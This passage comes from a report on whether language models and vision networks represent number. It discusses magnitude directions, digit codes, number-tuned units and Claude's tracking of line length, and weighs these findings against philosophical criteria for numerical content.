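A linear probe could decode the logarithm from this state perfectly, and a circular probe could do the same for the units digit. The circular component dominates the distances between nearby numbers, so 20 is closer to 30 than to 25, while the logarithmic component dominates over longer ranges. If the scale is linear instead of logarithmic, the points form a helix. Kadlčík and colleagues note that Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found such a combination in a language model.

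This helps to reconcile Cacioli's results with those of Levy and Geva. Apart from 15, all of Cacioli's numbers above ten end in zero, so a circle for the units digit would add nothing to most of the distances between them. Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if the smooth scales fitted badly, and he never ran that analysis because they fitted well. But a good overall fit doesn't rule out smaller circles, as the example shows.

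The two kinds of code are also less distinct than they sound. A sine wave with a period of 4,000 rises steadily from 0 to 1,000 and flattens towards the top, so over that range it is a compressed magnitude scale. It is much less compressed than a logarithm. The sine wave places 500 about 71 percent of the way up, while a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 places it at 90 percent.

### Numerals that look alike

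In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then predicted the ratings from edit distance and from a numerical distance based on logarithms, equal to one minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. Numerical distance alone explained about 61 percent of the variance and edit distance alone about 21 percent. Together they explained 73 percent.

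Length can't account for the numerical part of this result, because about 82 percent of the pairs have the same number of digits. Context changed the mixture of numerical distance and edit distance, but some mixture remained in both contexts tested. Writing the numbers as int(785), which programmers use for whole numbers, reduced the share that edit distance explained to 16 percent. Writing them as str(785), which marks a string of characters, raised it to 31 percent.

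The hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B contained a similar mixture. The outputs of a linear probe trained to predict numerical distance correlated at 0.92 with that distance, but also at 0.39 with edit distance. None of Cacioli's controls measures edit distance, though he says they answer this finding. Two numerals of the same length can share all, some or none of their digits.

String similarity can also lead to wrong decisions. Marjieh and colleagues gave models problems such as choosing between test tubes at 685 and 791 parts per million when the task needed 785. Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube with the more similar numeral over the one with the closer concentration on 37 percent of three-digit problems and 47 percent of five-digit ones. The second figure is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it may reflect guessing more than string similarity. Llama-3.1-70B made this error on 11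 percent of the three-digit problems, and GPT-4o on 0.02 percent.

GPT-4o's near-perfect score is surprising because edit distance explained 36 percent of the variance in its similarity ratings, compared with 11 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. So a model can rate numbers partly by how they are written and still compare their sizes correctly when the task calls for it. The question "How similar are the two numbers?" doesn't specify a kind of similarity, and a person might reasonably call 385 and 985 similar because they share two digits.

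A bias from digits does not rule out a representation of number, just as a bias from area did not rule one out with dots. Adults know how large 47 is, yet their judgments of written numbers also depend on digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) cites experiments in which reaction times changed abruptly at multiples of ten and in which people processed tens and units separately.

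### One explanation or a patchwork of cues?

Clarke and Beck's demand that a sceptic offer one principled rule also applies, to some extent, to numerals. Log magnitude explains much of both Cacioli's distances and the ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected, so it would be ad hoc to attribute the distances to length and frequency but the ratings to the first digit.

But sceptics about numerals have a better alternative explanation than sceptics about dots. The digits and their positions determine a numeral's length, its edit distance from other numerals and the number it stands for. A single digit-by-digit code explains both the errors in single digits and the similar accuracy for units, tens and hundreds. Such a code can also represent number, since a full set of digits specifies exactly one number. It would be more like written decimal notation than the approximate number system,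 because neighbouring numbers such as 199 and 200 can have very different codes.

The digit code does not explain the logarithmic distances. On a digit clock, 1 is two steps from both 3 and 9, so a model with only digit clocks would place 10 as far from 30 as from 90. On a logarithmic scale, 90 is twice as far from 10 as 30 is. Cacioli's set contains all three numbers and many similar cases, and the logarithmic scale fits the set well. These models most likely have both kinds of code, with the digits supplying the precision that exact arithmetic requires.

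A model may work out magnitude from the digits, much as the visual system works out depth from cues. In either case, the result could still represent the quantity if it kept tracking that quantity when the cues changed. Experimenters can change a model's cues by writing the same number in another way.

Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 4, in which 999 becomes 33213. Numerical distance then explained 34 percent of the variance in Llama-3.1-70B's ratings, down from 78 percent, while the share explained by edit distance rose from 11 to 37 percent. The ratings therefore depended heavily on notation. But base 4 is rare in text, and the model may have been bad at reading it.

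### Numerals, words and collections

Some of the best evidence that children represent the number of dots they see came from children who compared dots with tones. Similar evidence for a language model would be a direction that is fitted only to numerals but also orders number words, such as "forty-seven", and descriptions of collections that never state the number, such as a list of 47 purchases. Moving the hidden state along that direction should change the model's answers for all three kinds of input.

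Researchers have tried parts of this test, with mixed results. Cacioli planned to compare "47" with "forty-seven" but didn't do so. The models he tested did not place "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" together, which suggests that their duration scales are specific to each unit. Yuchi and colleagues compared decimals with scientific notation and found that one direction worked for both, but only when the probe was trained on both. A probe with thousands of dimensions can fit both sets of examples even if the model represents them largely separately, so testing the probe on a form it wasn't trained on is a stricter test.

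Levy and Geva ran that stricter kind of test on number words. Without further training, their digit probes recovered the numbers from "zero" to "fifty" with 68.6 percent accuracy at the best layer of Llama-3-8B. This is good evidence that numerals and words share a code. But the code is for digits, and a word such as "twenty-two" shows its digits almost as directly as "22" does, so the result doesn't show whether the two forms also share a magnitude direction.

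Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) came closest to a comparison across senses in *Beyond the Readout*. They gave Gemma4-12B-it, a model that accepts text and images, the same additions and subtractions as typed text and as pictures of text. They then searched the model's hidden state just before it answered for 22 dimensions that controlled the answer. When they replaced the values in those dimensions with values from another problem, the model gave that problem's answer 69 to 86 percent of the time.

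Using the dimensions from typed problems on pictures, or the reverse, had 53 percent of the effect of using each format's own dimensions. Rotating and rescaling the changes to fit the other format raised this to 91 percent, while rescaling alone did almost nothing. The model therefore arranges numbers in nearly the same pattern for both formats, but along partly different directions. A second model, Ministral-3-14B, gave similar results.

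The shared pattern might only reflect the digit that the model was about to write. Juan and colleagues therefore separated two groups of dimensions, 9 that the output layer uses to choose the next digit and 13 that it can't read. The 13 still carried information about the number. When two answers began with the same digit, swapping those 13 dimensions left the first digit unchanged but changed the second to the intended one 78 percent of the time. The pattern therefore encodes more than the next digit, but the 13 dimensions might hold the digit after that rather than the size of the number. The pictures also showed printed numerals, so the experiment compares two ways of reading numerals, unlike experiments in which children compare dots with tones.

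Other studies test only whether models answer correctly. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy in arithmetic drops substantially when numbers appear in scripts or formats that are rare in training text. A few worked examples or a table of the digits greatly narrowed the gap, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in reading the numerals. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) gave models puzzles about how languages build their number words. The models could not solve them consistently unless familiar symbols marked the operations, as in "twenty + three". Models could fail in these ways and still have a magnitude direction shared across formats, if they use it only after working out which number an expression stands for.

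None of these experiments tests whether numerals, number words and described collections share a magnitude direction. Finding a shared direction would not be enough to show that it tracks magnitude, because a model could translate "forty-seven" into "47", or count a list and then represent the total as a numeral. Preschoolers who could not yet count reliably were unlikely to be doing something similar. To test for this in a language model, experimenters would have to check whether its hidden states follow the size of a collection even when it can't give the exact number.

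## Do networks that count items represent how many there are?

When the Gettysburg Address is printed with at most 40 characters per line, the first line is "Four score and seven years ago our". The fourth word stands for the number seven. The line also has seven words, but no part of it gives that total. A reader who wants the total must first decide what counts as one item, because the same line has 28 letters, or 34 characters with the spaces. A reader of the numeral "7" doesn't have to decide this, because whoever wrote it has already done the counting.

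A magnitude direction for numerals is therefore poor evidence that a model can register how many items there are. Networks that take in the items themselves, such as dots in an image or characters in a line, provide a better test.

### Number neurons in monkeys

The neurobiologist Andreas Nieder and his colleagues have recorded from single neurons in monkeys while the animals judged how many dots they saw. Each number-tuned neuron fires most for one number, its preferred number. *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* describes a cell that fired most for six dots when the numbers ran from 1 to 30. According to the review *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, researchers have found such neurons in monkeys, crows and humans, and the tuning gets broader as the preferred number increases.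 We would expect this from Weber's law.

Some of these neurons respond to the number of sounds as well as dots, though the experiment that showed this used only one to four items, few enough for an animal to track individually. Diester and Nieder (2007), in *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex*, recorded from 692 neurons in monkeys trained to pair numerals with groups of dots. Many neurons had the same preferred number for both. One, for example, fired most for two dots and for the numeral 2. Jones (2007), in *Learning by Numbers in the Primate Cortex*, points out that many animals can judge quantities, but only humans have developed precise symbols for them.

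Other cells fire steadily more, or steadily less, as the number of items increases. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found parietal neurons that responded this way to between 2 and 32 items, whatever the items' size, density or colour. Noise can make such a cell appear to prefer a particular number. If an experiment uses only one to five items, a cell whose response keeps rising may happen to fire most for four. *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?* examines this possibility by simulating 200 rising and falling cells and analysing them as researchers had analysed real neurons. The objection is weaker for the cell that fired most for six, because a steadily rising cell would have fired much more for thirty.

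### Vision networks with similar units

In 2012, Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi published an early deep network with a visual sense of number. The network received images containing varying numbers of objects. It had no task or labels and learned only to model the images, as *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* explains. Stoianov and Zorzi then trained an output layer to compare numbers, and *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks* reports that the network's estimates showed the same pattern as those of people and animals. *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues, 2020) compared such networks with human participants and found that number was the main influence on the networks' judgments, but that other features of the images also mattered.

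In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network only to classify photographs, using about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. To look for number-tuned units, they then showed it 336 pictures, each containing 1 to 30 items. A third of the pictures had dots of random size and spacing. Another third kept total dot area and density constant across numbers, and the rest had mixed shapes within a convex hull of constant size. A unit counted as number-selective if its response varied with number but did not differ detectably between the three kinds of picture.

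Of the 37,632 units in the last layer, 3,601 (9.6 percent) passed this test. Their tuning looked much like that of monkey neurons and widened as the preferred number increased. The width was nearly constant on a logarithmic scale, though square-root and cube-root scales fitted the tuning curves about as well. Nasr and colleagues then fed these units' responses into a small additional network, which learned to tell with 81 percent accuracy whether two pictures had the same number of dots. When it made mistakes, the units had responded less strongly than usual to their preferred numbers.

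Zhang and Wu, in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, object that seven pictures for each combination of number and picture type are too few. With 20, the share of selective units fell to about 2 percent, and with 80 it fell to zero. They also ran the original test on an untrained network with random weights, and 12.8 percent of its units passed.

The drop to zero doesn't show that the units are insensitive to number. At the threshold Nasr and colleagues used, only about 376 units should have appeared to respond to number by chance, so most of the 3,601 they found were probably not flukes. Using more pictures also makes small effects of size or spacing easier to detect, and a single such effect disqualifies a unit. People would fail by the same standard, since dot size biases their estimates too. The units' responses most likely depend on both number and appearance.

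The result with random weights counts more directly against the claim that learning to recognise objects produces number detectors. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) found something similar in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*. They shuffled the weights within each layer of AlexNet, a network that had learned to classify photographs, and units in the shuffled network were still tuned to number. They think this suggests how newborn animals could have a number sense without learning it, whereas Zhang and Wu conclude that the test is too easy to pass. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* suggests that very little machinery may be necessary, because its network consists of simple filters and a step that divides each response by the activity around it.

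Number-tuned units are easy to obtain, so it matters more whether they still track number when the pictures change. Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to report the number of items. It was right 95.6 percent of the time on new pictures like those it had learned from, and about 60 percent of its units remained selective with 100 pictures per combination. Zhang and Wu then increased the variation in item size by half. Accuracy stayed at 95 percent for one item but fell to 72 percent for eight and 36 percent for thirty. The network had learned something about number that still held for small collections, but its answers for large ones depended heavily on familiar item sizes.

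The kind of network also affects whether counting is approximate. *Learning exact enumeration and approximate estimation in deep neural network models* compares a generative network like Stoianov and Zorzi's with a convolutional network like Nasr and colleagues', both trained to recognise exact numbers. The generative network developed units that rose or fell steadily with number, and its errors resembled those of the approximate number system. The convolutional network developed units that each marked the step from one number to the next, and it was almost always right.

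Some evidence suggests that such units affect a network's answers. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) found units that responded most to an empty picture. When they removed these units, the network became worse at judging zero in particular.

### Networks and joined dots

Nasr and colleagues' pictures had no lines joining the items, so their experiment can't show whether the units respond to separate objects or to a pattern of edges that usually accompanies them. In *Perceptual rather than physical numerosity is encoded*, Yu, Su and colleagues showed joined dots to AlexNet, another photograph classifier called VGG16, and eight people in a brain scanner. Joining the dots significantly changed which numbers the units in VGG16 responded to most. Yu and colleagues conclude that human brains and trained networks encode the number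 of items people perceive, not the number physically present.

If a unit is tuned to eight perceived items, it should respond most to a picture with more than eight dots when lines join some of them. But this shift alone wouldn't show that the unit is tuned to perceived items, because the lines also add ink and edges. If the units respond to separate objects, small gaps in the lines should largely undo the shift, just as they weaken the dumbbell illusion in people. Comparing trained and untrained networks would also help, because experience may contribute to the illusion. It grows stronger as children get older, according to PsyPost's *Children fall for a surprisingly simple numerical illusion*.

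### How a language model keeps track of a line

Language models count some things without being asked to. Many texts have a maximum line width, so a model predicting such a text must predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, does this. They rewrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that by the third line of a text, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

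In the Gettysburg example, the line has reached 34 characters after "our". The next word, "fathers", needs a space and seven letters, which would make 42 and exceed the limit of 40. The model never receives these figures. It receives tokens that average about four characters and carry no label giving their length. Gurnee and colleagues found that it solves the problem in three stages:

1. **Characters so far.** Several attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break. They assume about four characters per token and then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter.
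2. **Characters remaining.** Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, and together they give a fairly precise estimate.
3. **The next word.** Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the word the model is about to predict. If the word is too long, a line break becomes more likely.

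A linear probe can recover the character count almost perfectly from an early layer, with an R² of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, they found that the averages form a twisted curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions account for 95 percent of their variation. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 positions well separated, whereas a curve can do so in a small space. The model compares the character count with the line width by rotating one curve to line up with another.

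Ten features divide the curve into overlapping stretches. These features are recurring patterns of activation that an automated method extracted from the model. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The stretches widen at higher counts, as the tuning of number neurons does. Gurnee and colleagues also compare the features to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. *Neural Tuning for Ordinal Processing* (Hofstetter, Daghlian and Dumoulin, 2026) reports similar tuning for positions in a sequence, such as first and second, in human brains and in vision networks. Such tuning is a common way to encode ordered quantities, so finding it doesn't show that the quantity is number.

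The widening also does not establish Weber's law. A set of probes for the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters, but that figure covers all counts from 1 to 150. A test of the law would have to check whether the error at 120 characters is about three times the error at 40.

The interventions show that the model uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that contain it, the model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. They then altered the count in one prompt. The text was 50 characters wide, the current line had reached 42, and the next word needed ten, so the model predicted a line break. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Making this change in only six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break.

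They also tested the characters "@@", which can mark a place to start counting from in files that record changes to computer code. When they inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended to it, and this disrupted the model's prediction of the next line break. Most of the 180 pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect. The pairs with the strongest effects were mostly ones that are common in code, which suggests that the model was applying to prose a pattern it had learned from code.

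Other language models keep track of lines too. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on text wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9 percent of the line breaks and Qwen3-8B 62.5 percent. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7 percent and a smaller Pythia model 63.8 percent, so size is not the main factor. Several models had curves and hill-shaped features like those in Claude. But T-Tech used only one line width, so the number of characters used and the number remaining nearly always added up to 150. Its probes therefore could not be used to determine which of the two a model encodes. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the width.

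### The number of characters or the length of the line?

In text where every character has the same width, a line of 40 characters is 40 columns long, so the hidden states could represent either how many characters there are or how much of the line they fill. The model has to work out whether a word will fit, and this use of the information is at least as consistent with length as with number. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe line breaking as perceiving a visual property of text. The "@@" trick also works when the model has to say which of two pieces of text is shorter, which is a question about length.

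Unusual characters could distinguish between the possibilities. On many screens, a Chinese character takes up two columns. An accented letter can be stored as one character, or as a letter followed by a separate accent character that adds no width.

| Line | Stored characters | Visible characters | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 plain letters | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 Chinese characters | 20 | 20 | 40 |
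| 20 letters with separate accents | 40 | 20 | 20 |

An experimenter could find the curve with plain letters and then see where the other two lines fall on it. The Chinese line should lie near the plain one if the hidden states follow length, and near the accented one if they follow the number of visible characters. The model would need to have seen enough wrapped text of each kind, or it might misjudge how long the unfamiliar tokens are. Gurnee and colleagues mention the related possibility that a model could infer that a text used a font with letters of different widths and keep track of pixels instead of characters.

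Even a clear preference for visible characters would not show whether the model has a general representation of number or a measure that applies only to text. Gurnee and colleagues found curves for the row and column in a table that resemble the one for characters, so the model tracks more than one kind of item in a similar form. To test whether these curves share a representation, researchers could shift a hidden state to where it would be ten characters further along a line and check whether the model also misjudged the row.

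### Counting on request

Asking a language model how many words are in a line, or an image-and-text model how many apples are in a picture, tests counting more directly. But a model that numbers the words as it writes them ("1. Four, 2. score, 3. and") can answer correctly just by reading its last numeral. To test whether the model registers the size of a collection, experimenters have to make it answer immediately, without numbering the items first.

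Its errors would then show how it arrives at the answer. If it estimates as people do, the scatter of its answers should grow in proportion to the number. If it tallies items but misses each one with a fixed probability, the scatter should grow only with the square root of the number. The table assumes a Weber fraction of 0.15 for the estimate and a 5 percent chance of missing each item for the tally.

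| Items | Scatter of an estimate | Scatter of a tally |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 12.0 | 1.9 |
| 320 | 48.0 | 3.9 |

The tally would also be 5 percent too low on average. With a language model, experimenters would have to measure the scatter across many different lists or pictures with the same number of items, rather than across repeats of one.

Pictures used to test networks need the same controls for area and density that psychologists use with infants, and they should include unfamiliar objects. *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model* (2024) notes that people can see that there are three objects without recognising them, whereas deep networks often fail to grasp the structure of scenes unlike those they were trained on. A model that counts apples correctly but fails with unfamiliar shapes may have learned what pictures of three apples usually look like.

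Experimenters can change what counts as one item in a text without changing the text. The first seven words of the Gettysburg Address contain 28 letters, so a model's answer should change from 28 to 7 when the question changes from letters to words. Experimenters can then replace the seven words with seven longer ones. The model's answer about letters should go up, while its answer about words should stay at seven. If the answer about words also goes up, the model is relying at least partly on the length of the text.

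## Which arguments carry over from minds to networks?

Two findings in language models look most like evidence of a number sense. Llama-3-8B and similar models arrange numerals by size along a magnitude direction, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line along a curve in its hidden states. The table checks both findings against criteria that Carey, Núñez, Burge, and Clarke and Beck developed for people and animals. The verdicts are this report's own inferences from their arguments and the experiments on the models.

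| Criterion | Direction found for numerals | State found in counting characters |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Poor on the direction alone; digit codes beside it supply it | Approximate, as far as probes show |
| Successor structure | Missing from a logarithmic scale, present in digit codes | Not shown |
| Public symbols | Met, because the inputs are numerals | Not involved |
| Second-order character | No evidence | Weak evidence, since line length would explain it too |
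| One scale for all magnitudes | Similar shape for durations and distances; a shared direction not shown | Similar curves for table rows and columns; a shared curve not shown |
| Real-number content | Not shown by finely graded activations | Not shown by finely graded activations |

### Does the content belong to the direction or to the whole state?

The argument from imprecision rests on the premise that the system can't reliably tell neighbouring numbers apart, which is false of a language model. Llama-3-8B hardly ever gets a comparison of plain numerals wrong, and its digit codes easily distinguish 999 from 1,000. But this is not enough to show that the model represents numbers, because a machine that sorts tickets by serial number also distinguishes 999 from 1,000, and it may treat both as strings of digits.

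A critic could direct the argument at the magnitude direction alone, where 999 and 1,000 almost coincide. This is fair if the content belongs to the direction, but not if it belongs to the whole hidden state. Suppose a car shows its speed with both a needle and digits. If the driver uses the needle to stay near the limit and copies the digits into a logbook, each display has its own job, and one can be wrong while the other is right. If the driver never looks at the needle, it has no such job. Similarly, the direction has its own content if some later computation uses it separately from the digit codes.

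Some evidence suggests that exact answers may depend on a network's digit codes, and rough comparisons on a magnitude direction. Levy and Geva could sometimes produce an exact intended number by rotating a digit code, but almost never by shifting along a linear direction. Cacioli found that pushing along the magnitude direction slightly changed how Llama compared differently worded quantities. But the two experiments used different tasks, and neither tested whether rotating a digit code also changes a rough comparison.

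Mallory holds in *Representation in LLMs* that language models contain several kinds of representation side by side. Some are nominal, which means their form has no meaningful relation to what they stand for. Others have a form whose structure mirrors a structure in the world. If so, one hidden state can hold both a rough magnitude and an exact numeral, and there may be no single answer to what the state represents.

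Claude's character count is closer to the human case, because probes for the exact count recovered it only approximately. Later layers may extract the count more precisely than the probes did. If they don't, the argument from imprecision applies to Claude's count as it does to an infant's, and fails for the same reason.

### Successors and public symbols

Carey says the approximate number system obscures the successor function. A logarithmic direction in a language model does too, because adding one produces a smaller shift as numbers get larger. A digit code, which represents each digit as one of ten positions on a clock, does not have this problem. Adding one always turns the units clock by 36 degrees, and going from 199 to 200 turns the units, tens and hundreds clocks by one step each. A full set of clocks therefore has the regular structure that Carey finds missing in infants.

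Having this structure doesn't mean the model uses it to find the next number. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that a model can pass a test by relying on common patterns in its training text, and counting sequences are very common. A model that continues "forty-five, forty-six" with "forty-seven" may have done no more than a two-year-old who recites the number list. Carey's standard also requires that "three" apply to exactly three things, so a direction found only with numerals is no evidence that a model meets this requirement.

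Language models and infants do well on different parts of Núñez's list of minimal criteria for number. A model trained on text can use numerals, put them in order, relate them to one another and calculate with them. It is less clear that its numerals specify how many things there are, whatever the things may be. Infants and rats have no numerals, but they respond to collections.

Language models and pocket calculators both meet the strong reading of Núñez's requirement for public symbols. The requirement therefore cannot be sufficient for representing number, and we also need to ask what the symbols stand for within the system.

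Gallistel uses "numeron" to mean a symbol for a number in the internal code of a brain or another computing system, and Clarke and Beck accept the term as useful. In a language model, "47" is a numeral, the hidden state is a candidate numeron, and forty-seven is the number it might represent. Clarke and Beck point out that "4", "four" and "IV" all refer to the same number, while "100" refers to one hundred in decimal notation and to four in binary. If a direction tracks numbers rather than numerals, the state for "100" should move along it, close to the state for "4", when the text makes clear that the notation is binary. If the state stays where it was, the direction tracks the numeral, or the model has failed to interpret the notation.

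### What decides what counts as one item?

Clarke and Beck's main positive evidence is that the approximate number system depends on what counts as one item. For example, people give lower estimates when dots are joined in pairs. There is no such evidence for a direction in a network's activations that only orders numerals. A writer may describe the same collection as "12 shoes" or "6 pairs of shoes". The numeral changes because the writer counts pairs instead of shoes, and the position along the direction changes with it, even if the model doesn't divide anything into items.

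In the closest experiments with written quantities, models compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". To answer correctly, a model has to treat a dozen as a unit and multiply numbers given in the text to get 36. Working out that three yards are longer than eight feet takes the same kind of step, even though length is not a second-order property. Success in these experiments therefore doesn't show that a model represents number as a second-order property.

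Claude's line counting provides slightly better evidence. The model receives tokens of different lengths, but its curve tracks characters, so two lines of 40 characters should be close together on the curve even if one is 8 tokens and the other 12. The model therefore doesn't simply count the units it receives, which is some sign that it applies a sortal of its own. But a measure of line length would give the same result. The evidence would be stronger if the same states tracked words instead of characters when a text limited the words per line.

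### Is there one scale for number, duration and distance?

In its general form, Burge's hypothesis is that number, duration and distance share one scale, and something else in the system indicates which of them a given state measures. The evidence in people is disputed. Clarke and Beck cite Odic's study of children and Pitt and colleagues (2021) against a general magnitude system, while Henik and colleagues argue from neurophysiological evidence that at least one such system exists.

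Cacioli found compressed spacing for numbers, durations and distances, but this doesn't show that they share a scale, because separate scales can each be compressed. His 19 durations and 14 distances also used mixed units, such as seconds for short durations and years for long ones. Some of the ordering may come from the unit words, if a model places "seconds" closer to "minutes" than to "years".

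The models' failure to place "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" together seems to count against a shared scale even within one kind of quantity. It rules out a hidden state that contains only magnitude, but it does not rule out a shared direction within the state. Suppose one coordinate holds the base-10 logarithm of a duration in seconds, and another is 0 for "seconds" and 3 for "minutes":

| Expression | Duration coordinate | Unit coordinate | Distance from "120 seconds" |
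|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 2.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 minutes | 2.08 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 240 seconds | 2.38 | 0 | 0.3 |

The two equal durations are ten times as far apart as the two unequal ones, yet the first coordinate tracks duration perfectly in either unit.

A stricter test would fit a direction to plain numbers and apply it unchanged to durations and distances. It would have to use the hidden state at the end of each expression, because a model that reads from left to right processes the "47" in "47 minutes" or "47 metres" before it reaches the unit. If the preceding words are the same, the hidden states at "47" are identical, so a match there would not be evidence of a shared scale.

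If the test failed, the direction probably would not represent pure magnitudes. That would not refute Burge, because his hypothesis is about a capacity that evolved in animals. If the test succeeded, the model might still contain a shared scale without using it.

### Fine gradations

Gallistel and Gelman argue that the brain represents real numbers because its vehicles of representation are continuous. This argument would be even weaker for networks than for brains. Cacioli ran his models with 16-bit activations, each of which can take at most 65,536 values, and every finite value is a fraction. By the same reasoning, his models could represent fractions but not √2, which is absurd.

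If a language model uses the sign "√2" as people do, it may represent an irrational number, however coarse its activations are. When a model counts the characters in a line, by contrast, its hidden states can vary more finely than the count. A researcher can place a hidden state halfway between those for 40 and 41 characters, but no line has 40.5 characters.

### What could give a direction its content?

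Clarke and Beck acknowledge that they have no general theory of content to explain why the approximate number system represents number rather than numerosity. They think the leading theories, from the philosophers Nicholas Shea (2018) and Karen Neander (2017), are not detailed enough to distinguish the two. Shea asks which correlation or correspondence with the world a system exploits to succeed at its tasks. Neander asks what evolution or learning selected a state to respond to.

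Neither theory easily separates number from numerosity. A bush with more berries always has more of both, so an animal that benefits from tracking one also benefits from tracking the other. The theories are more useful when one candidate can vary without the other, as when two different numbers have numerals of the same length.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies Shea's approach to language models, though not to their representations of number. In a structural correspondence, relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, place cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. According to several models of route planning, rats use this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal. A magnitude direction also has a structural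 correspondence, since distances along it mirror ratios between numbers.

Correspondences are too common for this to be enough. Williams sets two further conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them.
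- **Relevance to success.** The system must do better because the correspondence holds. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids, but the match wouldn't help the frog.

Language models give similar hidden states to words for similar colours, but those states may correspond to how people use the words rather than to the colours themselves. Williams proposes changing a model's hidden states to match either the world or the text more closely, and checking which change helps more. This test requires cases where the world and the text differ. For example, he suggests that "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the country's capital.

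An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) comes close to this. They moved hidden states for city names away from the positions that matched the cities' real coordinates, and the models became less accurate at identifying each city's country. As Williams notes, they didn't compare this with the effect of changing how well the hidden states matched text.

For numbers, simple patterns in text are a less plausible alternative account of what a model represents. Few if any documents contain the sum 48,317 + 26,905 = 75,222, so a model that solves it can't rely on having often seen those numerals together. A more plausible alternative is that the model represents written numerals and the rules for carrying digits. Those rules match addition exactly, so anything that corresponds to the numbers and their sums also corresponds to the numerals and their rules. Williams's experiment could not separate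 the two, because strengthening one correspondence would strengthen the other. Shea's approach then has to rely on the task. If the task is to tell whether 47 chairs are enough for 52 guests, success depends on the numbers of chairs and guests, not only on the numerals.

### What did training reward?

Williams argues that a model's training determines what counts as success. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in existing text. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but most people kept writing "Warsaw". A model with only this training would still succeed by answering "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. Many models then receive further training in which people rate their answers, often for honesty and helpfulness. Williams thinks this can give a model the task of answering truthfully, in which case "Warsaw" would be a mistake.

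Arithmetic has no similar story, because no event can change the sum of three and four. But the order of numerals in text can still differ from the order of the numbers they usually represent. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, although the number 9.11 is smaller than 9.9. A model trained only to predict text succeeds if it follows whichever order the surrounding text uses.

This account has an odd consequence for Cacioli's results. The logarithmic pattern was about as strong in the base version of Llama-3-8B as in the instruction-tuned version, with logarithmic differences explaining 88 and 86 percent of the variance. If instruction tuning rewarded true answers about quantities, the two versions could have nearly identical states with different contents. The states' function would at most be to help predict text in the base model, but in the tuned model it might also be to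 track how large a quantity is.

Williams allows that a model might represent facts about the world as a step towards predicting text, so the base model's states could still represent number. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident about language models in general. They argue that these models meet key conditions of informational, causal, structural and selection-based theories of representation. Even if they are right, researchers would still have to show what each state represents.

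The case that Claude's character count has content is stronger on either theory. The characters in a line are part of the text, so the count avoids Williams's main difficulty, which is that models trained only on text seem to have no dealings with the world beyond it. Pretraining directly rewarded correct predictions of line breaks. The model also compares its count with the line width by rotating one curve to line up with another, so it uses a relation between states, as Williams requires. But neither theory determines whether the count's curve represents the number of characters or the length of the line, because the two vary together in most of the text where counting helps.

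### Clear patterns that the model may not use

In Cacioli's experiments with Llama, pushes along the magnitude direction affected comparisons more specifically at layer 5 than at layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest. On Shea's theory, if the model compares quantities by using the rougher pattern in layer 5, that pattern is the better candidate for representing magnitude. The clearer pattern in layer 23 would represent magnitude only if some other task depended on it. Cacioli suggests that the layer 23 pattern may help the model predict how a text about quantities continues.

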